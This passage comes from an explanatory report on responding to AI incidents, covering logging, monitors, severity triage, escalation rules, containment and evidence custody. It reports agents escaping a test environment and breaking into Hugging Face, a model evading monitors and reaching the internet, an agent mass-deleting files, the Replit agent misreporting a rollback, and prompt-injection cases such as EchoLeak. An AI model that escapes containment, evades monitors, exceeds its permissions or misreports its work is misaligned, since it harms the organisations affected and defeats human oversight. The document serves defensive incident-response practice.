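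The Japan AI Safety Institute describes roles more generally in its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS). Security teams, including the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and the security operations centre, write and carry out the response policy. The chief AI officer and the chief information security officer set the organisation's direction and lead the preparations. The institute wants executives to give this work a continuing budget, and for comparison it cites a Forrester estimate that conventional incident response takes 10 to 15% of security spending. Its checklist for the chief AI officer has five questions about whether the officer understands the risk and has pictured a response. None concerns a decision during an incident, so an organisation that adopted only these roles would still not know who can revoke the refund agent's payment tool.

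The institute also imagines an AI "Incident Judge" that infers the cause of an incident and selects the smallest part of the system to shut down. In one scenario, the response is over before any person intervenes. Such speed could be useful when an agent acts faster than staff can read alerts, but the judge gives a model authority to stop business systems. An organisation that wants one should list its powers in the matrix and name a person accountable for its choices.

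### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

The retailer rents its model, so another company controls some of the decisions and records. CoSAI classes model developers, agent developers and model hosts as providers, responsible for the model's robustness, safety training, standard safeguards and secure servers. It classes application developers and the organisations that use the applications as consumers, responsible for managing prompts, filtering inputs and outputs for their own purpose, monitoring compliance and detecting incidents.

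CoSAI's 2026 framework is more detailed, with eight types of actor and exactly one accountable party for each component. In its example, a prompt injection gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for keeping its customers' systems apart, which limits the damage. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation had to classify the data, decide what the chatbot could read and maintain incident procedures.

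The retailer built its own agent, so it has the duties of both application developer and deploying organisation. It is therefore responsible for most of what it can fix quickly, even though the model provider is responsible for some of the weakness.

The word "provider" can be ambiguous in a contract. CoSAI's 2025 framework counts application developers among the consumers, but its 2026 framework maps them to the "AI provider" role in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. In that standard, a company that trains models is an "AI producer". Contracts are safer if they name each company and its tasks.

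They should also say who keeps which records, as a hypothetical case from the Japan AI Safety Institute illustrates. One company supplies a model, a second trains it further for call-centre work, and a third uses it to answer customers. An attacker hides an instruction in the database of frequently asked questions, and the system begins telling callers that all returns are free. The supplier reports that the model is working normally, the second company finds nothing wrong in its training logs, and the investigation stops there. Both companies may be right, but the useful evidence would be the database's edit history and a log of the entries the system retrieved, which neither necessarily holds.

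CoSAI expects model providers to publish version changes and vulnerabilities, and platform providers to notify customers of incidents. The retailer can turn these expectations into contract terms that require a named emergency contact with a response time, notice before the model changes, a stated retention period for the provider's logs, and a promise to suspend deletion on request.

These terms apply between the companies and do little to protect the retailer from claims by its own customers. CoSAI cites the case of an airline that a Canadian court ordered to pay 812.02 dollars after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the Japan AI Safety Institute discusses, similarly attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

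### What developers and deployers should keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the records needed to test each possible cause of an agent incident, from training choices to a misreading at a single step. It lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

An activity log records the model's transcript and the inputs and outputs of the scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles prompts, runs filters and passes commands to tools. If a filter removed an error message before the model saw it, a log of the model alone would not show that. When one model checks another's work, the company needs the logs of both.

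System documentation describes how the developer built, trained, tested and protected the system. Ezell and colleagues also want a change log for every new version that covers training data, feedback, training methods and scaffolding. For example, OpenAI wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have together contributed to the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update, and nobody can test that explanation without a list of the changes. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend secure programmes that give investigators access to the same model version and operating environment, on site if necessary.

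Tool records cover each tool's version, the instructions the agent had for using it, how the agent got access, what it tried to do, what the tool returned and any errors. They should also describe the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some of this never appears in an activity log. For example, a browser agent's saved screens may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

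Ezell and colleagues would let a company include only a redacted log, the exact version, non-sensitive settings and a basic description of the tools in an incident report, and keep the complete records in case investigators ask for them. In the EchoLeak case, they found that public advisories described what happened but omitted the information needed to explain why Copilot obeyed the email's instructions. Investigators would still need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, any reasoning, and the change log for Microsoft's defences. Ezell and colleagues based their list on an analysis of causes and have not tested it in real investigations with full access, so companies should expect to revise it.

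### One agent step, field by field

The table shows a minimum log entry for one step of the refund agent, with invented values. Most fields match CoSAI's list of log attributes. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also asks for the system prompt's version and approvals, and Ezell and colleagues ask for sampling settings and reasoning.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
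| Time | Saturday, 02:14:07 UTC | Order of events across systems |
| Run and step | Run 48213, step 6 | Link to earlier steps and to other agents |
| Identity | Agent's service account, acting for customer session 7719 | Whose permissions the agent used |
| Model version | The provider's dated version, not just the product name | Which model produced the output |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; seed if available | How much chance entered the output |
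| System prompt | Version 31 and its hash | Which rules applied |
| New input | Customer's message or the last tool result | What the model had just read |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, revision 12, with a saved copy | What the model relied on |
| Model output | Unedited reply and any available reasoning | What the model produced |
| Tool call | Payment tool, version 4: refund 89 dollars | What the agent tried to do |
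| Approval | None required | Whether a person agreed |
| Result | Success, with transaction number | What actually happened |
| Safeguards | Input filter passed | Which checks ran and what they found |

Recording the model version is necessary because a provider can update a model without changing its product name. An engineer who reruns Saturday's message on Monday may then be testing a different model without knowing it.

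Sampling settings control how the program picks each word or part of a word from the model's probabilities. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the most likely option, and at a higher one it picks less likely options more often. A refund error that occurs once in a hundred tries at a temperature of 0.7 might almost never occur near zero, so ten clean reruns at the wrong setting are even weaker evidence that the error is gone than ten at the right one. A seed is a number that starts the random choices. Even with the same settings, a model may not repeat its answer exactly, which is why CoSAI wants the raw output preserved.

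The log needs a copy of each document the system retrieves, because the originals can change. If the log holds only a link to the returns policy and an employee corrects the page on Sunday, the evidence that it was wrong on Saturday is lost.

### Storage, privacy and trust in the log

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent performs 10,000 runs a day of 20 steps each, and that its system prompt and tool descriptions take 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text of about four bytes each). Suppose each step also adds 1,000 tokens of output and tool results, plus 1,000 bytes for the other log fields.

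At every step the model reads the whole run so far, so a log that saves each complete input stores the early text 20 times. The inputs for one run come to

20 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 290,000 tokens.

A log that saves the full text at every step, along with the 20,000 new tokens and the other fields, takes about 1.26 megabytes a run, or 12.6 gigabytes a day at 10,000 runs. A log that saves the opening text once and then only the new text at each step takes about 120 kilobytes a run, or 1.2 gigabytes a day. Two years of logs would take about 9.2 terabytes with the first method and 0.9 with the second. The smaller log is enough only if the software also records each time it shortens or summarises earlier text, because otherwise nobody can rebuild what the model read. Saving one 500-kilobyte screenshot per step would add 100 gigabytes a day to either log.

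For text, privacy is probably a bigger obstacle than storage. The logs contain customers' names, orders and complaints, so a stolen copy is a data breach. Ezell and colleagues note that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from keeping or sharing logs. Where full prompts are too sensitive, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing either redacted text or a hash with details such as time and user. Redacted text is much more useful for investigations, because a hash can confirm that a prompt matches one the investigator already has but cannot reveal an unknown instruction that an attacker wrote. Where the law allows it, keeping an encrypted full copy that few people can open, for a limited time, preserves the most evidence.

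Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that a company extends when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that can make purchases or handle dangerous information. They report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. Thirty days can be too short for agents. OpenAI did not find the June 26 cryptocurrency payment until September, and under a 30-day rule the transcript would have been deleted by then.

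Some customers also had zero-retention agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic, under which the provider stored none of their data by default unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may make a full investigation impossible, though strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse. A deployer that signs one should therefore save its own inputs, outputs and tool records, but it may still lack the model's reasoning if only the provider can see it.

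A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. An agent with broad access to a server could change or delete a log stored there by accident, because of an injected instruction, or to hide an action. A separate program between the agent and its tools should write the log, using an account that the agent cannot use. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an entry later breaks the chain. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the retailer should keep a copy of the latest hash on another system. The payment system's own records provide an independent check on the log.

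### Testing whether the plan would work

In *AI-IRS*, presented at the NIST workshop, Nimura (2026), chief researcher at the Japan AI Safety Institute, argued that a response plan is not enough. Nimura wants organisations to recreate real incidents and see whether staff can find the affected part and stop it while people take over its work, rather than just repeat the tests from before deployment. Nimura acknowledges that the institute's document does not specifically describe organisational readiness, so its scheme is better at judging whether the system can be controlled than whether the right person will respond.

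Tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, help organisations prepare. Brennen describes a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. CoSAI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, along with simulated attacks by an internal team and practical drills that measure response times. Its tabletop scenarios come from its list of attack cases, so an organisation that follows the advice literally would rarely practise for a malfunction that no attacker caused.

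The retailer could rehearse the refund case. An analyst on weekend duty tries to revoke the agent's access to the payment tool in a test copy, while a colleague times it and checks that customers can still reach a person. Someone who did not build the agent gets the number of a run from six weeks ago and has to identify the model version, the policy page the agent read and whoever approved the payment. Another employee calls the provider's emergency contact. In a second round, the organisers plant a false returns policy and give the team only the logs. They should also run the exercise once with no attacker. If the security team finds no intruder and closes the ticket, the plan still has no owner for incidents like the original refund case.

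## Detecting harmful behaviour and deciding how serious it is

In a real incident, unlike in a drill, somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. They then have to decide how serious it is, often with little information. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so an organisation needs a way to discard those quickly without missing the few that matter.

### Where the first signal comes from

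The first sign of an AI incident can come from software, staff or outsiders. One important kind of software is the monitor, an automated check that reads transcripts or system activity and raises alerts. The monitor is often another AI model.

| Source | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security tools | Network scans, odd logins, new administrator accounts | Harmful answers; damage done with valid permissions |
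| Monitors that read transcripts | Forbidden tool calls, deception, plans to get around a limit | Runs they do not cover; behaviour nobody told them to look for |
| Output statistics | Drift; sudden changes after an update | Single events, however bad |
| User complaints | Harm that users notice and dislike | Harm that users cannot see, or that they welcome |
| Staff reports | Oddities that no rule anticipated | Whatever happens when nobody is looking |
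| Outside researchers and affected organisations | Flaws and damage the owner did not look for | Systems they cannot reach |

Security tools detect an agent once it behaves like an intruder, which can be late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI began responding after a July 19 security alert about unusual activity involving access permissions, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

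A monitor that reads transcripts can flag harmful behaviour earlier, because an agent often writes down what it intends to do. In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But monitors help only with the runs they cover, and according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI did not run its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the July tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought, or written reasoning, better than its predecessor did and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers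 told it to.

Output statistics can reveal problems without anyone reading transcripts. Suppose the refund agent normally approves about 100 refunds a day. If customers act independently, the daily count typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100) in either direction. An alert set at 130 would go off by chance about once a year. Several hundred extra refunds in one weekend would trigger it, but ten wrong refunds a day would be hidden by the ordinary variation. Refunds also rise and fall with seasonal sales, so the retailer should compare each day with similar days.

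Microsoft warns on its security blog that organisations without this kind of measurement may first learn of an incident from social media or customer complaints. Complaints were an especially poor guide in the refund case, because customers had no reason to complain about receiving money they were not owed.

Employees sometimes notice problems that no detection rule covers. In May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. These observations help only if staff know where to send them and someone with authority reads them. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends formal intake channels for internal reports, user complaints and vendor alerts. An organisation should add a channel for other outsiders, since they may learn of an incident first. Hugging Face announced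 the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to it.

### Why most alerts are false

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alerts, because harmful runs are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete one million runs a day, ten of which are harmful. The company's monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If a person spent ten minutes on each alert, reviewing them all would take about 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

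The company can add a second check before anyone gets a call, such as a stronger model that reads the whole transcript. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones:

| Stage | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second check | 8.1 | about 10 | 45% |

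The last figure is 8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 10). People now review about 18 alerts a day, which takes three hours, but the company misses an average of 1.9 of the ten harmful runs instead of one.

This gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the same harmless pattern triggers both, the second check might keep 10% of the false alerts, and then only 7.5% of the alerts that reach people would be real. The share also falls to 7.5% if the original checks stay the same but there is only one harmful run a day instead of ten, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alerts when harmful runs are rare.

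Reviewers may also have to read distressing material. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks, and acknowledges that this reduces a team's capacity. A company should allow for that when it decides how many alerts its people can handle.

OpenAI built a longer version of this filter after the July attack. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first layer is a set of activation probes, detectors that need little computing power and look for patterns in a model's internal activity. They accept some false alarms to miss less. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating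 agent reconstructs what happened, and can run code to do so. Diario TI adds that, for sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. Reinforcement learning runs on the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes.

The investigating agents are divided into security investigators, which look for cases that may need intervention, such as an escape from a test environment, and alignment investigators, which look for behaviour worth studying. A smaller organisation can make the same division with two queues, so that interesting transcripts do not delay urgent ones.

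OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. In the example above, a 5% sample would add about 50,000 runs a day to the second check. The monitor misses one harmful run a day, and the sample would include that run on only about one day in 20, which is too rarely to prevent much harm. But over time the sample can reveal what kinds of behaviour the monitor overlooks, which studying its alerts could not.

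*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, with large differences between workloads.

The 90% catch rate in the example is an assumption, and real rates are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of harmful runs. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, without published independent validation. The replay is also a fairly easy test because OpenAI expanded the system in response to that incident, and replaying one incident cannot measure how many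 false alarms the system raises on an ordinary day.

### A scale for severity

An alert that passes the checks needs a severity level, and the number of exposed records or affected machines is not enough to set it. Microsoft recommends also considering the field where an organisation uses the system, the people affected and the type of content, because wrong medical information is far more dangerous than a wrong answer about trivia. It also cautions that a severity scale can guide judgement but not replace it.

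The scale below is one workable version. The analyst rates five factors from 1 to 3:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | None, or a nuisance | Lost money, data or service | Injury, very large losses or exposure of sensitive data |
| Possible harm if nobody acts | As above | As above | As above |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo the effects easily | Staff can undo most of them, with effort | Nobody can undo them |
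| Spread | One user or one copy of the system | Many users or several copies | All users, or other organisations |
| Authority | Kept to its instructions and permissions | Broke an instruction but used only the access it had | Got around a control, used access nobody gave it or hid what it did |

The starting level is the higher of the two harm ratings. If any of the other three factors scores 3, the level goes up by one, so the scale runs from 1 to 4. When the analyst does not know a rating yet, the inventory limits how high it can be. For example, an agent without a payment tool cannot have paid anyone.

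Three invented cases show how it works. In the first, the retailer's agent makes several hundred wrong refunds. In the second, a pharmacy's chatbot tells a parent to give a child three times the safe dose of a medicine, and a pharmacist notices before the child takes any. In the third, a coding agent that a software company is testing finds a colleague's password in an old file, logs in to another team's server, reads some file names and returns to its task.

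| Case | Actual harm | Possible harm | Reversibility | Spread | Authority | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong dose | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Borrowed password | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The chatbot gets the highest level although it has harmed nobody, because any other parent could receive the same answer and an overdose may do permanent damage. The refunds are the only case with a measurable loss, but they get the lowest level. Adding up the ratings would have put the refunds (10) above the password case (8), even though an agent that uses a stolen password on a harmless server might later use one on a dangerous server.

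Ratings can change as the analyst learns more. If the server turns out to hold customers' medical records, the possible harm rises to 3 and the case to level 4. The analyst should record the time and reason for each change.

The levels are only useful if each one requires a response. At level 4, the on-call engineer stops the system immediately and calls the incident commander at any hour. At level 3, the on-call engineer gets a page and has a short time to explain the activity or pause it. A level 2 case goes to the system's owner the same day, and a level 1 case joins a weekly review that looks for patterns. The Coalition for Secure AI also considers regulatory exposure during triage, which belongs in a separate field because even a modest incident can trigger a legal deadline.

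OpenAI is developing its own severity framework for signs of misaligned behaviour. Its example triggers are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another organisation's security controls. All three concern AI systems exceeding their authority, and they can apply even if no one has been harmed.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

An escalation rule sets out who must hear about an alert, how soon, and what happens if they cannot resolve it. OpenAI published its rule in August 2026, and it works as follows:

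1. When the monitors surface concerning activity, the system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those responders may end the experiment.
3. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

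The most useful feature of OpenAI's rule is that a confusing alert leads to a pause. Under many other procedures, a system keeps running until somebody proves that it is doing harm.

The rule allows a slower response than its name suggests, because its first time limit starts when the monitors surface the activity, which may be some time after the activity began. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer model checks reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, and that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. Even then, a decision could come up to 90 minutes after the activity began, with 30 minutes until the check, 30 until the notification and 30 to decide. The September breach reached a human reviewer in 18 minutes, but that is a single case.

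Some harm happens too fast for any such rule to stop. The coding agent that reportedly deleted 48,218 files did so in under two minutes. Only a check that runs before the action can prevent such damage. Codex has an optional mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

The rule also depends on somebody answering the page. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. The retailer could adopt the basic rule without OpenAI's monitors. If refunds exceed the usual range, the analyst on duty gets 30 minutes to show that they are valid. If the analyst doesn't do so in time, or nobody answers, the payment tool switches off.

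### The cost of stopping for nothing

Microsoft holds that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal. This is true when escalating means a phone call, but less so when it means a shutdown. OpenAI writes that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. These were deliberate decisions, not responses to false alarms, but they show how much an interruption can disrupt research.

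Stopping an AI system in response to an alert is worthwhile, on average, when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *H* is the harm that stopping would prevent, and *C* is the loss that stopping would cause.

Suppose stopping an agent costs 500 dollars in staff time and lost business. In the earlier example, *p* is 0.9% before the second check, so stopping the agent is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least about 56,000 dollars of harm. After the second check, *p* is 45% and the threshold falls to about 1,100 dollars. Automatic stops therefore usually belong after the second check, unless stopping is nearly free or the possible harm is extreme. Making stops cheaper, for example by saving the agent's work more often, also lowers the threshold.

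The formula omits the effect of false stops on staff. A team that has halted ten harmless runs this week will be more inclined to dismiss the next alert, and the people whose work it interrupted will press for a less sensitive monitor. Managers should therefore publish the number of false stops, but they should not reward responders for keeping it low.

### Mistaking an incident for a test

Responders can most easily avoid a false stop by finding an innocent explanation for the alert. In a company that tests AI systems, the most convenient explanation is that the alert came from a test. OpenAI's responders accepted that explanation in June 2026 and failed to grasp the significance of further warning signs in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

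A hacking test is supposed to produce scans, break-in attempts and other activity that sets off security tools, so the test often partly explains an alert. But tracing an alert to a test only identifies which system caused the activity. The responder still has to find out whether the test permitted it. For example, an agent that scans its assigned target is doing its task, but it may be escaping if it also scans the server next to it.

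Responders can quickly tell permitted testing from harmful behaviour if the testers write down the permitted targets, accounts, tools and network addresses beforehand. A responder may close the alert only if the activity falls within those limits. Somebody outside the testing team should confirm the decision, because that team loses the most from a pause in testing. The responder should also record the reason for closing the alert, which software can help draft. If the same test produces another alert, the next responder should reopen the earlier ones and read them all together, since several small oddities may be parts of one larger event.

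People outside laboratories offer similar explanations. On the Saturday of the wrong refunds, an analyst might assume that the retailer is running a promotion with a longer return period. The analyst should find written confirmation of the promotion before closing the alert.

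## Containing a model or agent while keeping the evidence

Once a responder decides an alert is real, or runs out of time to rule it out, somebody has to stop the harm. Many actions that stop an AI system also erase or change the records that would explain what it did. Before choosing an action, the responder needs to know what it will stop, whose work it will interrupt and which records to copy first.

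### From blocking a message to locking the weights

The table lists containment actions roughly from least to most disruptive. A workload is a running copy of the system. Locking the weights means restricting access to the model's files so that nobody can load, copy or retrain it.

| Action | What it stops | What it breaks | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input or account | The known message or sender | Almost nothing | Later attempts, if the system drops blocked messages without logging them |
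| Tighten filters | Similar messages and outputs | Some legitimate requests | The model's unedited output, if the log keeps only the filtered version |
| Limit the rate of requests | Nothing completely, but harm builds up more slowly | Heavy users, and other agents that depend on this one | The usual pattern of activity over time |
| Remove a tool or credential | Every action that needs it | Features that rely on it | Permissions and session records, if staff delete the account instead of disabling it |
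| Require human approval | Actions the reviewer recognises as harmful | Speed, and work outside office hours | Little, if the log records what the reviewer saw |
| Return to an earlier model version | Faults that the newer version introduced | Prompts and tools adjusted to the newer version | The current configuration, if the old one overwrites it |
| Stop the workload | Everything this copy does | The whole service | Working memory, temporary files and unsaved parts of the run |
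| Withdraw the model | Use through every service its developer controls | Every customer's application | The chance to rerun the same version |
| Lock the weights | New copies, restarts and further training | Research, and investigations that need the model | None, unless somebody deletes the files |

The order varies between systems. The refund agent can still answer questions without its payment tool, whereas a badly adjusted filter might turn away half its customers. An agent that loses one tool may look for another way to finish its task, as OpenAI's model did when the government website blocked its request. Cutting the agent's internet access as well blocks many of those alternatives.

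*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for companies that offer advanced models over the internet, suggests making most of these actions less damaging by keeping a list of approved customers who retain access when others lose it. In one hypothetical case, a company cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except customers such as emergency services. In another, the company considers the same exception but withdraws the model from everyone, because attackers are getting past its filters faster than it can repair them.

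Withdrawing a model gets harder as customers come to depend on it. The framework notes that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many applications built on it. Companies may be more reluctant to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies use, though OpenAI shut down a family of models after the attack on Hugging Face.

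### A plan for the weeks before anyone knows the cause

Brennen recommends a short-term containment plan for every system. The plan covers the time between the first alarm and the discovery of the cause, which can be weeks, so it has to include a reduced service that the organisation can sustain.

Having staff answer the chat may not be a workable fallback for the retailer. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and a person needs six minutes for each, replacing it would take 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. If the retailer limits the chat to urgent cases, say 5% of the total, six or seven people can manage. The retailer should therefore define an urgent case in its plan and tell other customers how long they will wait.

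The plan should also state where each switch is, who may use it, which records to copy first and what conditions must be met before returning to normal. Microsoft's minimum test is that staff can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting for the cause. An hour is too long for an agent that can delete files or make payments. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) want responders to be able to revoke an agent's access to one connected service in minutes, without reinstalling the whole application.

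Another decision to make in advance is whether to watch a live incident or interrupt it, which Brennen calls "surveillance vs. interdiction". Watching an attacker can reveal other stolen accounts, the attacker's aim and the full extent of the damage. Interrupting limits the harm but alerts the attacker. If there is no attacker, watching is much less useful, because the transcripts already show what the agent did and staff can study a copy of the agent elsewhere.

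Brennen leaves the choice to each organisation. A cautious rule would permit watching only if the activity cannot hurt anyone outside the team, a person or program can stop it at once, and the commander has set an end time. Responders can often meet the first condition by replacing the real database with one full of invented customers. Without such a substitute, continuing to watch would put people outside the team at risk.

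A plan might also let the agent contain its own mistakes. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's situation for signs of an incident, guides the agent through containment and recovery with its own tools, and then writes rules to block similar incidents. In tests on three types of agent, rules written by a model could be nearly as effective as rules written by developers. This approach could suit small errors, such as a duplicate order that the agent can cancel. It is not enough on its own when the agent itself is suspect, because the same planted instruction or false belief may affect the clean-up. The Replit agent, for instance, wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. The main switch should therefore be outside the agent.

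### What to save, and in what order

Evidence about an AI system disappears at different speeds. This order suits most incidents with a model or agent:

1. Transcripts, including runs still in progress. They show what the model read and did, and a short retention period may delete them.
2. Memory and retrieval stores. The next conversation can change them, so the team should copy them and then make them read-only.
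3. The exact model version and configuration, including the system prompt, sampling settings, filters and tool descriptions. An engineer who tries a quick fix may overwrite them.
4. Tool logs from the payment system, database, email service and other connected systems. They usually last longer and provide a check on the transcript.
5. Machine images, which are complete copies of a computer's disk and sometimes its working memory. They are large and slow to make, and they rarely explain why a model chose its words.

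The last item moves to the top if the agent ran its own programs on the machine or an intruder may have been on it. Working memory may then hold the only trace of a program that was never written to disk, and that trace is lost when the machine shuts down. Pausing a virtual machine, where the platform allows it, preserves its memory.

The sources disagree on whether to copy first or contain first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends "forensic copies before containment", including copies of the model's weights. On its security blog, Microsoft puts containment before investigation and has the investigation run in parallel. File size helps decide which to do first. At one gigabyte per second, a day of the refund agent's transcripts (1.2 gigabytes) takes about a second to copy, whereas one terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes. An agent leaking four records a minute would leak about 67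 more while the weights were copied. The weights do not change while the model answers questions, so an order not to replace or delete them protects them just as well for the time being.

Responders can avoid most of the conflict between containing an agent and keeping the evidence by cutting access before they reset anything. Disabling a credential stops the harm and leaves the agent's memory, settings and files as they were. For an attack in which a hidden trigger sets off many agents, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends starting by revoking credentials, blocking outgoing connections, stopping automatic forwarding, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. Responders can take all these steps without knowing where the trigger is.

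Some common containment steps reset the system. For agents with memory, the coalition lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would erase the best evidence of a planted note. For a basic chatbot, it suggests lowering the temperature, which changes how often a fault appears. Staff should copy the memory and record the old settings before taking any of these steps. But if somebody could be injured in the meantime, staff should act at once and write down what they destroyed.

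### Chain of custody for a model

A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. It lets an outsider check that the file an investigator examined is the one a responder collected. For a laptop, the record is a label and a list of signatures. A model is harder to label because its behaviour depends on many files.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* lists the components to preserve or hash, which include the base model, adapters (small files that modify a model's behaviour), the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), the template that arranges a conversation, startup prompts, plugins, tool descriptions, memory databases and retrieval indexes. Comparing only the weights can miss the places where tampering is most likely. Finding malicious code in a plugin does not prove that the model has a learned backdoor.

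One person copies each item to storage that nobody can overwrite and computes its hash, and a second person recomputes the hash. The team sends a list of the hashes, with times and names, to someone outside the team, such as a lawyer. Investigators then work only on further copies. A retailer that rents its model cannot hash the weights, so it should ask the provider to state in writing exactly which version served the affected requests, and to promise to keep that version.

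*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), on forensic work with agent logs, explains that a tool log can establish what an agent submitted and what came back, whereas the agent's explanation only records what it wrote. If the agent cites a source as "in-3", the investigator also needs a saved record of which document had that label. A correct guess is not enough, because nobody can check it against the evidence.

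Planted instructions can also still influence a model after they are stored. An AI assistant asked to summarise the logs reads the attacker's text too, so the coalition recommends isolated environments for such tools. Meghnagi and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which safety training makes a model refuse to analyse hostile material, and advise arranging access to a suitable alternative beforehand.

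### The limit in Article 73

For some systems, the law also governs the conflict between stopping harm and preserving evidence. Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act applies to serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page also forbids the provider to investigate by changing the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" before informing the authorities.

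The paragraph requires notice but does not mention permission. It restricts investigations, so a provider could argue that it does not cover an emergency shutdown. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets alteration broadly, with factors that include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwritten data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. On that reading, returning to an earlier model version could require notice. The guidance is a draft and does not bind courts, but neither it nor the paragraph expressly exempts emergency containment.

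A provider can reduce the risk by disabling access first, keeping a complete copy of the system as it was, and telling the authority before it retrains, updates or resets anything. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, so not knowing the cause is no reason to delay. If the provider has to alter the system immediately to prevent injury, it should give notice as early as it can and record why it could not wait. The draft would also apply the provider's duties to a deployer that cannot reach the provider, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, but the same steps would help the retailer in a dispute with its model provider.

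### Copies, memory and old faults

Stopping one copy of a model may leave others running. The same version may serve another region, a test environment or a partner's product, and each deployment may have its own credentials. If the weights have leaked or the developer has published them, no one can withdraw every copy. In the *Deployment Corrections* case that ends in full withdrawal, attackers use another company's leaked model to develop their attacks, and the withdrawal does not affect that model.

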